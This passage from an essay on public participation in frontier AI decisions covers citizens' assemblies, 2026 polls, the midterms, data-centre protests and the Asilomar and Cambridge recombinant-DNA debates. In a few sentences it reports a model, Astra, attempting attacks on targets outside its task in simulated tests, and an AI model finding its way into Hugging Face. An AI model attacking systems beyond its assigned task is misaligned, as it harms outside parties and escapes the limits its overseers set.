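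An assembly also takes time. The French one took nearly nine months, while OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first public warning about the model. A week of interviews is faster but gives people no chance to hear evidence and change their minds. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* largely answers the objection by having assemblies work out what a society values and how much risk it is prepared to bear. They are well suited to this work, which doesn't ordinarily require them to diagnose an urgent technical incident. An assembly could spend six months on a risk limit, a legislature could adopt it, and a regulator could apply it to a model within days. A later assembly could review how the regulator had used the limit.

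Secrecy is harder to deal with. Some of the evidence about a dangerous model would help an attacker, and the American government has classified some of its benchmarks. To set a limit, members would need to know how often a model attempted an attack and how much damage it could do, but not how the attack worked. The UK AI Security Institute published how often Astra attempted attacks in its simulated tests. To check whether a particular model met the limit, members would have to trust the officials who summarised the secret results, or nominate a few people to see the evidence under security clearance and report back. No assembly on AI has tried either arrangement, so the case for letting citizens set a limit is considerably stronger than the case for letting them approve each release.

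## Do polls, elections and protest give the public a part in the decision?

A citizens' assembly lets a small group of people think hard about one question. Polls, elections and protests involve many more people, but they seldom address anything as specific as whether a company should release a model. In autumn 2026, Americans used all three to express considerable unease about AI.

### Five polls, five questions

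Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls, each with its own wording.

| Poll (2026) | Sample and margin of error | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 points | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence is moving too quickly", too slowly or about right | 59% too quickly, 6% too slowly |
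| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 | What US companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace, 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | Whether US companies should stop or slow down developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace, 5% move faster |
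| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | Whether AI technology in the US is "developing too fast", not fast enough or about right | 64% too fast, 8% not fast enough |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 | Whether AI is "advancing too quickly or too slowly" | 71% too quickly, 1% too slowly |

In every poll a majority thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down or stop, and no more than 8% wanted AI to go faster. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but most Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast in three of the four polls that published results by party. In the fourth, by CBS News/YouGov, 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop.

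Quinnipiac found 77% in favour of stopping or slowing down, and CBS News/YouGov found 55%. Sampling error cannot explain the 22-point gap, because the margin of error on the difference is only about 4 points, but the wording may explain much of it. Quinnipiac tied "stop" and "slow down" to a safety evaluation but not the other two answers, so choosing the current pace seemed to mean going ahead without one. The condition also made a stop sound temporary, which may be why 30% chose it, compared with 12% in the CBS News/YouGov poll.

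However, two separate polls cannot prove this. Quinnipiac usually interviews people by telephone, while YouGov surveys volunteers online. The polls also took place about a week apart, in a month full of news about AI. To isolate the effect of the wording, a pollster would have to give two versions of the question to random halves of the same sample. Donald Rugg published a famous early comparison in 1941, in which similar groups of Americans answered two versions of a question. In one group, 62% said the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% of the other group said it should forbid them.

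YouGov's two polls also differ by 16 points, perhaps because YouGov asked for a different kind of judgement in each. Someone can think AI is advancing too quickly and still want American companies to keep up their pace, for fear that China will overtake them. President Trump made roughly this argument in September when he said "whoever wins AI, wins".

### What a poll leaves open

Polls are good evidence of which way opinion leans and how widely people share it, but much weaker evidence of what people would give up. None of the five questions included a trade-off, such as a delayed medicine or a lost lead over China. However, Wiblin cites a finding that four in five Americans, including nearly 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. This makes it harder to dismiss the five polls as a reaction to questions without trade-offs, though "slow"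 could mean a delay of a week or a decade.

Polls also provide little evidence of which rule people want. Quinnipiac did not specify who should evaluate a model's safety or what result would be good enough. OpenAI could argue that it did what the 77% wanted when it paused some training and tested Astra before releasing it, while a campaigner could cite the same 77% to support banning releases until a government agency approves them.

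A pollster could ask what yearly chance of catastrophe people would accept, but the answers would be hard to interpret. In 1999 James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys of how much people would pay for small reductions in a risk to their health. The amounts typically rose much less than proportionally with the size of the reduction. A respondent who accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster might therefore give nearly the same answer about 1 in a million, although the first risk is a hundred times larger. Members of an assembly at least have time to work through what such numbers mean.

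American opinion also differs from opinion elsewhere. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. Half of Americans were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans and a median of 34% across the countries. There seems to be more agreement about regulation. A University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries found that 70% thought AI needed regulating. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. All three surveys came before the break-in at Hugging Face, so opinion may have hardened since.

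### How far AI figured in the midterms

The Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026, and by early December they had won 260 of the 435 House seats, with two still undecided, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*.

AI was not the main issue for voters in the 2026 US midterm elections. About four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). More than half said government corruption was "crucial" to their vote for Congress (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026).

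Estimates of AI's part in the election result appear inconsistent. The Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). An NBC News poll in October found that 3% considered AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. But in NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

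These figures can all be right, because a voter can name only one most important issue but several major factors. Someone whose electricity bill has doubled might name the cost of living as the top issue and still blame a data centre. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) makes a similar point, but concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not.

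It is harder to tell whether the issue changed any votes. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) classed the records of 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans as favourable to the AI industry. But the article came out the day after the election, before many results were known, and the figure means little unless we know what share of the Republicans who won similar districts had such records.

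Better evidence comes from an August survey of 1,000 adults, which its researchers describe in TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Opponents of local data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But this is a correlation, and people may instead have adopted their preferred candidate's view of data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area but voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

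### Who paid for the campaign

Two political funding networks focused on AI. Public First, which wants stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Its backers included Anthropic and Dario Amodei. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million. Its backers included the investor Marc Andreessen and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Brockman gave $25 million and planned to give the same amount again, but dropped the plan after many OpenAI employees objected.

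The biggest fight between Public First and Leading the Future was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's law on frontier AI, lost even though Public First spent $15 million to support him, more than the $8 million Leading the Future spent to defeat him. Overall, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates reached Congress, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general election races.

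Some people in the industry gave far more to broader campaigns. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the midterms. About $224 million of it supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz spent $116 million, mainly to support Republicans, according to the same report. All three had many interests besides AI, so these sums do not measure what they spent to influence AI policy.

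The money clearly did not decide the election. Donors may still get a hearing that most voters never do, and one sympathetic senator can help block or weaken a bill. Both AI networks relied heavily on tech money, so even the campaign for stricter rules depended partly on money from a developer those rules would cover.

### Data centres and protest

Most people have nowhere to object to an AI model, but they can usually object to a data centre because it needs land, water, electricity and often a permit from local officials. More than 500 jurisdictions had approved bans or temporary halts on data centres before the midterms, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). On election day, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A ban in Alhambra, California, received 82% of the vote, and 11 municipalities in Ohio passed outright bans.

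Opposition also changed state policy in Texas. Governor Greg Abbott had called the state the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he said it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. When the advocacy group Public Citizen found that some permits were still going through, the state shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott then lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium on construction.

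Residents can also use the courts. In New Mexico, an environmental group challenged the wells that would supply Project Jupiter, a $165 billion data centre complex that OpenAI and Oracle are building. The group argues that the state ignored its own rules on notifying the public (Levy, 2026, *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*).

These local vetoes are real but poorly suited to controlling frontier risk. When people in the August survey were asked to explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. A ban may just move a data centre to the next county. It also applies equally to a building that trains a dangerous model and one that stores family photographs. Less computing power might slow the development of new models, but a town council has no way to require safer ones.

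Protesters have also gone directly to the developers. On 29 September 2026, they demonstrated outside OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco. In June 2025, the campaign group PauseAI had protested outside Google DeepMind's London office over the late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two months later, the group organised an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety commitment. Parliamentarians are harder for a company to ignore than protesters, but Google had released the model in March, before both the protest and the letter.

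### Can an election settle a question this specific?

The column in The Business Times argues that the new Congress has a mandate to oversee AI more strictly, and there is a reasonable case for this. Candidates told voters what they would do, and some had already worked on AI regulation. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, both incoming House members, shaped state AI laws in California and Colorado. Polling also supports the argument. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. A representative who votes for stricter oversight can fairly claim to be doing what many voters want.

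Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech policy group Chamber of Progress, calls talk of an AI election "wish-casting" and says the vote was a referendum on Trump and his economy. The Democrats' plans partly support this view. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) describes a 100-day agenda focused on living costs and oversight of the Trump administration, with early votes on health care.

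Because elections bundle issues together, the winning party's policies may be the less popular ones. Suppose five voters care equally about prices, a war and AI. Three of them each agree with the Red party on two issues and with the Blue party on the third, which is different for each voter. The other two agree with the Blues on everything. If they all vote for the party they agree with more often, the Reds win by three votes to two, even though three of the five prefer the Blues' policy on every issue. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. The 2026 polls suggest that this did not happen with AI, which the election results alone could not have shown.

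The problem gets worse as proposals become more specific. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, called for an agency that would evaluate frontier models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration evaluates drugs. He also supported public ownership of half of the largest AI companies. His victory does not show how many of his voters wanted the agency, the shares, both or neither, let alone how much risk they would want such an agency to allow.

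A referendum can separate one issue from the others in an election, as Austria showed in 1978. After protests against the country's first nuclear power station, which was ready to open at Zwentendorf, the government held a national vote on whether to open it. Bruno Kreisky, the chancellor, supported opening it, but 50.5% of voters said no, and the station never produced nuclear power. Six months later Kreisky's party won a general election with 51% of the vote, its best result. Anyone who looked only at the general election might have concluded that Austrians wanted the power station.

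## Are these decisions political contests or technical administration?

Most people accept that some choices belong to voters and others to engineers. Austria's voters, for example, could decide whether to open the power station at Zwentendorf, but not how thick its reactor vessel should be. People disagree about which kind of choice most decisions on frontier AI are. One view is that they are mainly technical administration, so elected bodies should set the goals and leave the rest to specialists. The opposing view is that they are political contests, and that it matters a great deal who gets to take part.

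### The case for delegation

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone gave a leading defence of independent agencies in *Regulating Europe* (1996). Part of the case for them is their expertise. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) cites James Landis, a former head of the SEC, who argued in 1938 that modern industry required government by trained experts. (Landis admitted this was hard to reconcile with democratic accountability.) But politicians can get expert advice without giving up the decision. Majone's stronger argument is that politicians can't make believable promises about decisions they keep for themselves.

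The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the problem in 1977 with the example of a flood plain. A government that wants nobody to build there announces that it will never pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses, protecting the houses is better than letting them flood. People expect this, so they build anyway and the government pays for the defences.

Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose safeguards for a new model cost $2 billion, and the government threatens to block any model without them. The developer expects the government to back down, so it builds the model without safeguards. Blocking the model would now cost the economy $5 billion, while releasing it would cause $4 billion of expected harm, so the government allows the release. An agency that had to block such models whatever the cost would rarely need to do so, because developers would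 buy the safeguards rather than lose their products.

Central banks are the usual example of delegation. A politician who faces an election has a reason to keep interest rates low, and people who expect this raise prices and wages in advance. In 1997 the British government gave the Bank of England control over interest rates. The Chancellor of the Exchequer still sets the inflation target, now 2%, and the Bank's governor must publicly explain any miss of more than one percentage point.

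Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no slower growth. This is a correlation, and the economist Adam Posen argued that a powerful financial industry opposed to inflation could produce both the independence and the low inflation. The theoretical case for delegating monetary policy to independent central banks is more convincing than this evidence.

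### What delegation needs

Delegation to independent agencies works well only if people broadly agree on the goal. Majone therefore thought agencies suited policies that could make nearly everybody better off, and that elected politicians should decide policies that take from some people to benefit others. Releasing a risky model is partly a decision of the second kind, because the developer collects the revenue while outsiders bear most of the danger. By Majone's reasoning, elected politicians should choose the risk limit, though an agency could apply it.

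People also need to be able to tell whether the agency is succeeding. When British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, the public could see that the Bank of England had missed its target. A regulator that allowed too high a risk of catastrophe might look successful for twenty years if no catastrophe happened in that time.

Finally, whoever delegated the authority must be able to take it back. Parliament can change the Bank's mandate, and the Treasury can overrule the Bank in extreme economic circumstances. This power matters because an agency may come to know much more than the politicians who supervise it. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that agencies can also drift from their original goals. He takes rules from administrative law on when to delegate, what to delegate and which procedures keep an agency to its goals. He wants to apply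 them to AI systems that help govern other AI systems, but the same problem arises with human officials.

OpenAI's release of Astra resembled delegated administration in that it had a written framework, a threshold and an advisory group. But no legislature had set the level of risk that OpenAI applied, or given the company authority that the legislature could later withdraw. On the scale in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, delegation to non-democratic actors is a sign of strained legitimacy, and legitimacy fails altogether when private actors exercise something like governmental authority without being accountable to the people affected.

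### The case for seeing a contest

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the outcome of a conflict depends on how many people join it. He compared politics to a fight that draws a crowd. The fighters' strength at the start is a poor guide to who will win, because the crowd may join in and will seldom divide evenly. The winning side therefore tries to keep the conflict private, while the losing side tries to bring in more people.

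Suppose a committee of three developers and two outside testers votes 3–2 to release a model. Four people from hospitals and banks that the model might endanger then join the committee, and three of them vote against release. The release now fails 5–4, although nobody has produced new evidence.

Experts can also influence who takes part by deciding what counts as technical. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this boundary-work in 1983. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support for science. Tyndall stressed that science was practical and based on observation when he compared it with religion, but that it was theoretical when he compared it with engineering. Both descriptions were reasonable, and each helped scientists against a different rival.

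AI safety has boundaries of this kind. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field's boundaries affect which researchers people regard as experts and include in public debate. It notes that people often treat some research on preventing harm from AI as marginal to the field or outside it. The British government also drew such a boundary in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers were entitled to set that priority, but doing so also changed whose expertise was relevant.

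Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and public policy at Harvard, examined American scientific advisory committees in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). She found that advisers and officials had to negotiate where science ended and policy began. Whether a question was called science or policy tended to determine which group decided it. In her account, committees often worked well because they had room to negotiate that boundary.

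Political scientists use "depoliticisation" to mean putting a disputed choice into a technical form that is harder to challenge. In 2001 Peter Burnham described it as putting the political character of a decision "at one remove", and the independence of the Bank of England was one of his main examples. Majone's supporters and Burnham can agree on all the facts about the Bank and still disagree about whether its independence protects the public from politicians or shields politicians from public pressure.

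Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller distinguished several ways to depoliticise a decision, including handing it to an arm's-length body, adopting a fixed rule and persuading people that there is no alternative. Frontier AI has rough equivalents in outside auditors, capability thresholds and the claim that a race with China leaves no choice.

None of this proves that a technical decision hides a political choice. A threshold may simply be sensible. Anyone alleging depoliticisation needs evidence that other options were feasible, that whoever chose had an interest in the result, and that people who might have objected lost their chance to do so.

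### How recent papers apply these ideas to AI

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, look for this kind of evidence in four older technologies that promised to act for their users, including the ad blocker. In 2019 Google announced new restrictions on extensions to its Chrome browser. Ad blockers were still allowed, but extensions could no longer inspect and cancel web requests as freely, and they could submit only a limited number of filtering rules. Google cited security and speed. It was also the largest seller of the advertising that people were trying to block. Firefox kept the older system, which shows that there was another option.

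Gamba and colleagues' most interesting case is spam filtering. Inboxes improved greatly, while users lost most of their organised ability to challenge how filters work. When results are good, people may not notice that they have lost control until they want a decision changed. But better filters may also have given users less to complain about. Gamba and colleagues acknowledge rival explanations for particular events and argue that none accounts for the whole pattern. Four cases cannot settle whether they are right, particularly since they chose the cases to cover different outcomes.

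They think the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body behind the Model Context Protocol, is heading the same way, because users' organisations have no formal standing there. The protocol is new enough that outsiders could still change this.

In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) argues that when regulators decide whom a risk threatens and how much of it is tolerable, they tend to favour people whose interests already count. She also argues that some AI technologies are too uncertain for anybody to calculate a risk, which is a problem for any rule that depends on such a calculation.

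*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a related complaint about the International AI Safety Report, arguing that safety depends on how technical and non-technical factors interact, and that engineers who study the safety of whole systems have known this for decades. The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument, because an AI model found the way in, but OpenAI's staff had decided to continue the test after an alert.

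Two other papers are more openly political. Khlaaf and West accuse the US Department of Government Efficiency of presenting a transfer of political power as a technical transition by promising that AI could do much of the work of career officials. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that powerful institutions use phrases such as "technical necessity" to seem justified without giving reasons. This surely happens, but some things are technically necessary, and people can't tell which from the phrase alone.

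Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three influential texts, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns of human extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen celebrates unlimited growth, and the Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on present injustice. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three camps treat the future as largely fixed, which narrows the policies that people consider. But they also find that the third text treats AI as something people can reshape or refuse, which counts against their claim. The study covers only one text from each camp, so it is better at showing how a story can narrow the policies people consider than how often this happens.

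### Asilomar, 1975

The early debate over recombinant DNA tests this question better than most of these papers do, because scientists and then city residents considered much the same danger within two years. In the early 1970s some biologists feared that a bacterium with genes from a tumour virus might escape and cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them complied.

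The following February, about 150 scientists met for three and a half days at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) records that about 90 were American and the rest came from 12 other countries. Berg made the final choice of whom to invite. A few lawyers spoke, and 16 journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

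The organisers kept the discussion to safety. According to the South Seattle Emerald (2025), they excluded biological weapons from the discussion on the grounds that a 1972 treaty already covered them. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), wrote that they also excluded genetic intervention in humans and possible abuses of the research. On the third morning, participants received a letter in which Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group, said that such decisions needed public participation. The participants did not formally discuss the letter.

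That evening the lawyers warned the scientists that the public and the government would insist on a say. Fredrickson writes that this strengthened their resolve to "close ranks" and finish the job themselves. Schattschneider would have expected this. The next morning the scientists agreed that work should resume under safeguards matched to the danger. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, one after protesting that he had not seen the wording. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

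The Asilomar meeting shows that experts can act without waiting for a legislature. They halted seemingly dangerous work for months, then agreed on rules within days. In an article for the Nobel Prize website, Berg took the frequent calls to repeat the "Asilomar Process" as evidence that it had succeeded. The consensus at a reunion 25 years later was that it had succeeded only because the organisers had limited the questions to safety, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015).

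But Asilomar was more self-regulation than delegation. No elected body had set its goal, and the people writing the rules wanted to do the research they were regulating. Many of them also understood the danger better than anyone else. At the time, they could get the knowledge they needed only from the kinds of experiment they had postponed.

### The Cambridge review board, 1976–77

Harvard's plan for a new laboratory reopened the argument in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council held two crowded hearings, then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments requiring P3 or P4 containment, the two highest of four levels. The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

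James Sullivan, the city manager, explained his choice of members in a letter published by the City of Cambridge (1976). He considered a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral residents, but he expected the supporters and opponents to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because scientists were the ones who disagreed and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. So he chose residents "from different walks of life".

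The board that reported in January 1977 had eight members. Besides the nurse, the nun, the engineer and the former mayor, they included a specialist in infectious diseases and another former city councillor. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who sympathised with Science for the People, also served. The board could hire consultants, see laboratory plans and ask for reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It worked rather like a jury, requiring proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt".

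After about five months, the board recommended allowing research at the P3 level under the NIH's rules and some stricter conditions. Probably the most important condition, which Dalton describes in *DNA, Eventually*, was that experimenters at that level use weakened bacteria that rarely survive outside a laboratory. The city's rules also required safety training and gave technicians seats on the committees that reviewed experiments, according to the National Library of Medicine. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that when the council voted, the mayor first proposed a complete ban. After it failed, he joined the other eight members in approving the board's proposals. The ordinance prohibited research at the P4 level.

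The rules hindered some scientists. David Baltimore of MIT complained that the city prohibited work that the NIH allowed, and Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space until their own was ready. Companies later valued the rules. When Biogen, a biotechnology firm, looked for an American site in 1980, its managers chose Cambridge partly because neighbouring towns had not settled the question. The city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and Biogen helped revive and extend it. Scheffler counts ninety communities in the Boston area that had their own rules by 2024.

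The board's main conclusion was similar to that of the Asilomar scientists, as both allowed the research to continue under safeguards. This is evidence against the strongest form of the view that these decisions are political contests, in which letting new people take part reverses the result. But this case covers only one city, and the board could start from rules that scientists had already written.

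New participants did change the conditions. The scientists had concentrated on containing organisms inside laboratories, while residents and their allies asked about technicians' training, an exhaust system that would face a daycare centre, and the sewers. In 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company said the bacteria were harmless, but the incident showed that the residents had been right to ask about the sewers. The city's rules also applied to private companies, unlike the NIH's.

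The lay members reopened only some of the questions that Asilomar had left out. They considered the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside their remit because the city had asked them only about public health. Whoever writes the instructions for an assembly or board may therefore affect its agenda more than its members do.

### Matching participation to the problem

Some scholars reject the choice between technical administration and political contest. *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, criticised the usual practice of letting experts finish their analysis and then explain it to everyone else. It recommended combining analysis, which uses methods that specialists can check, with deliberation, in which people discuss and question what they have learned.

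Political judgments and technical work inform each other. Hospitals might tell AI testers that they fear a long shutdown more than stolen records. The testers would then measure how long an attack could keep a hospital's systems offline. If the answer was an hour, the hospitals might worry less. If it was three weeks, they might ask whether backup systems would help, which the testers could study next. The National Research Council called this "getting the right science," as well as "getting the science right."

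Discussion can also continue indefinitely. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, prefers deliberation to a purely technical approach to AI policy because the problems are complex and disputed. He separates setting the rules of discussion, arguing over what an AI system means for society, and making a decision for which somebody is accountable. He organises his framework around AI's possible benefits to complement methods that focus on risk. This is useful because a group that hears only about dangers will probably be too cautious.

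The German sociologist Ortwin Renn proposed a rule for who should take part in decisions about a hazard. Agency staff can handle a simple, familiar hazard alone. If the hazard's causes are complex, staff should bring in outside experts. If even the experts are seriously uncertain, the people who would gain or lose should help decide how cautious to be, because a mistake would harm them. If people disagree about values, the wider public should take part. The table applies Renn's rule to three decisions about frontier AI.

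| Decision | Main difficulty | Who should take part |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a cyber test | Complex: specialists must work out whether and how an attack succeeded | The developer's staff and outside experts |
| Setting a limit for release | Uncertain: nobody can estimate the harm reliably, and people disagree about how much to tolerate | Also those at risk, such as hospitals and software firms; the public on how much harm is tolerable |
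| Setting the overall pace of development | Disputed in values: faster progress may bring cures sooner but also more danger and disruption | Also the general public, directly or through elected bodies |

Even the first row involves some judgement about which mistakes are worse, which is known as the problem of inductive risk. A vote would be a poor way to make that judgement for each test, but outsiders could help write the general scoring rules. The release limit is the hardest to classify. Fry's argument that some AI risks are incalculable is a good reason not to call it merely complex. A developer might call it that, which would keep the decision among experts.

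Whoever places a problem on Renn's scale therefore has considerable power. Renn would have risk assessors, officials and the main stakeholders do this in a preliminary discussion. Schattschneider could fairly reply that people will now fight over who joins that discussion. That fight would at least be open and concern a narrower question.

### What happened in 2026

If frontier AI decisions are mainly technical, competent people with the same evidence should mostly reach the same conclusion. Evidence should also sometimes persuade them to decide against their own interests, and promises should last longer when an independent body is responsible for keeping them.

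Some events in 2026 fit this view well. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical even though Irregular's results were less alarming than OpenAI's own. The UK AI Security Institute found that clearer instructions nearly eliminated Astra's attacks on targets outside its task, which a vote could not have established. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, as Majone would expect when the body that makes a promise is free to change it.

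The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 fits less well. The company and the US government reached opposite conclusions about whether the model was too dangerous for foreigners to use. They may have used different evidence, but the government published none, so outsiders can't tell.

If the contest reading is right, people should fight over membership before there are any findings to dispute. That happened at the United Nations in February. The United States voted against the members of the scientific panel and Ukraine objected to one of them, months before the panel published anything. The companies planning a Standards Authority likewise had to consider who could join before it had set a single standard. (In Europe, Reporters Without Borders had left the talks on the Code of Practice over what it covered.)

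People who are losing a private argument can also be expected to try to bring more people into it. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies appealed to the US government to help slow AI development, something few of them could have achieved at work. Opponents of data centres, who had no say over the AI models inside them, took their opposition to local ballots and nearly always won.

The evidence that these decisions have been depoliticised is mixed. OpenAI reported Astra's abilities and judged the remaining risk acceptable in the same post, so readers could easily have taken both for technical findings. Audits under the White House Accord also don't examine the company's choice of acceptable risk. But the pace of development is still openly treated as a political matter. The heads of rival companies argued about it in public, President Trump threatened developers who slowed down, and pollsters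 asked thousands of Americans what they thought.

The UN panel is some evidence against the view that these decisions are political contests. Governments had argued over who should be appointed, yet the panel's varied members published a common assessment within months. However, it is easier for a panel to agree when it doesn't have to decide anything.

No developer is known to have given hospitals, software firms or randomly chosen citizens a vote on whether to release a frontier model, so the most important prediction, about whether their votes would change the decision, is untested.

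### Does calling a choice political turn evidence into a weapon?

A serious objection to treating every technical finding as a move in a political fight is that a company can then dismiss any result it dislikes as the work of its opponents. In 2004 the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who had spent much of his career studying how scientists construct facts, worried that opponents of climate policy were using similar arguments. He quoted a Republican strategist who had advised politicians to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty about global warming.

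People can view these decisions as political contests and still believe that facts are not matters of opinion. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) recommends that researchers distinguish disputes about evidence from conflicts over values. A useful test is whether two people would still disagree if they accepted all the same measurements. OpenAI and the AI Security Institute got different results when they tested whether Astra would attack outside targets. Whether the institute's simulation was realistic enough is a question about evidence, and a developer that doubts it should run a better test. But even if both organizations agreed that a model attacks outsiders in one realistic run out of a thousand, they could still disagree about whether anyone should release it.

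Some decisions fall between political contest and technical administration. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) points out that every method of evaluation involves choices about what to measure and how to weigh it, and concludes that these choices should be visible, documented and open to challenge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends that researchers publish enough for outsiders to check their claims, partly because a small community has so much influence on policy. Such rules would make it harder to hide a value judgement in a test or to dismiss an honest test as politics.

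Treating every decision as technical can damage evidence just as badly. Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argued in 2004 that when people can fight over values only by disputing the science, each side finds respectable research to support its position, and more research may prolong the fight. A developer that thinks a risk limit is too strict should be able to argue for a looser one, but if the limit is supposed to follow from the science, the developer can only attack the test.

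The Cambridge board is some evidence that people can keep the two apart. George Wald, a Harvard biologist, opposed recombinant DNA research, and his colleague Matthew Meselson supported it. They still disagreed after the board reported in January 1977, but both praised its work.
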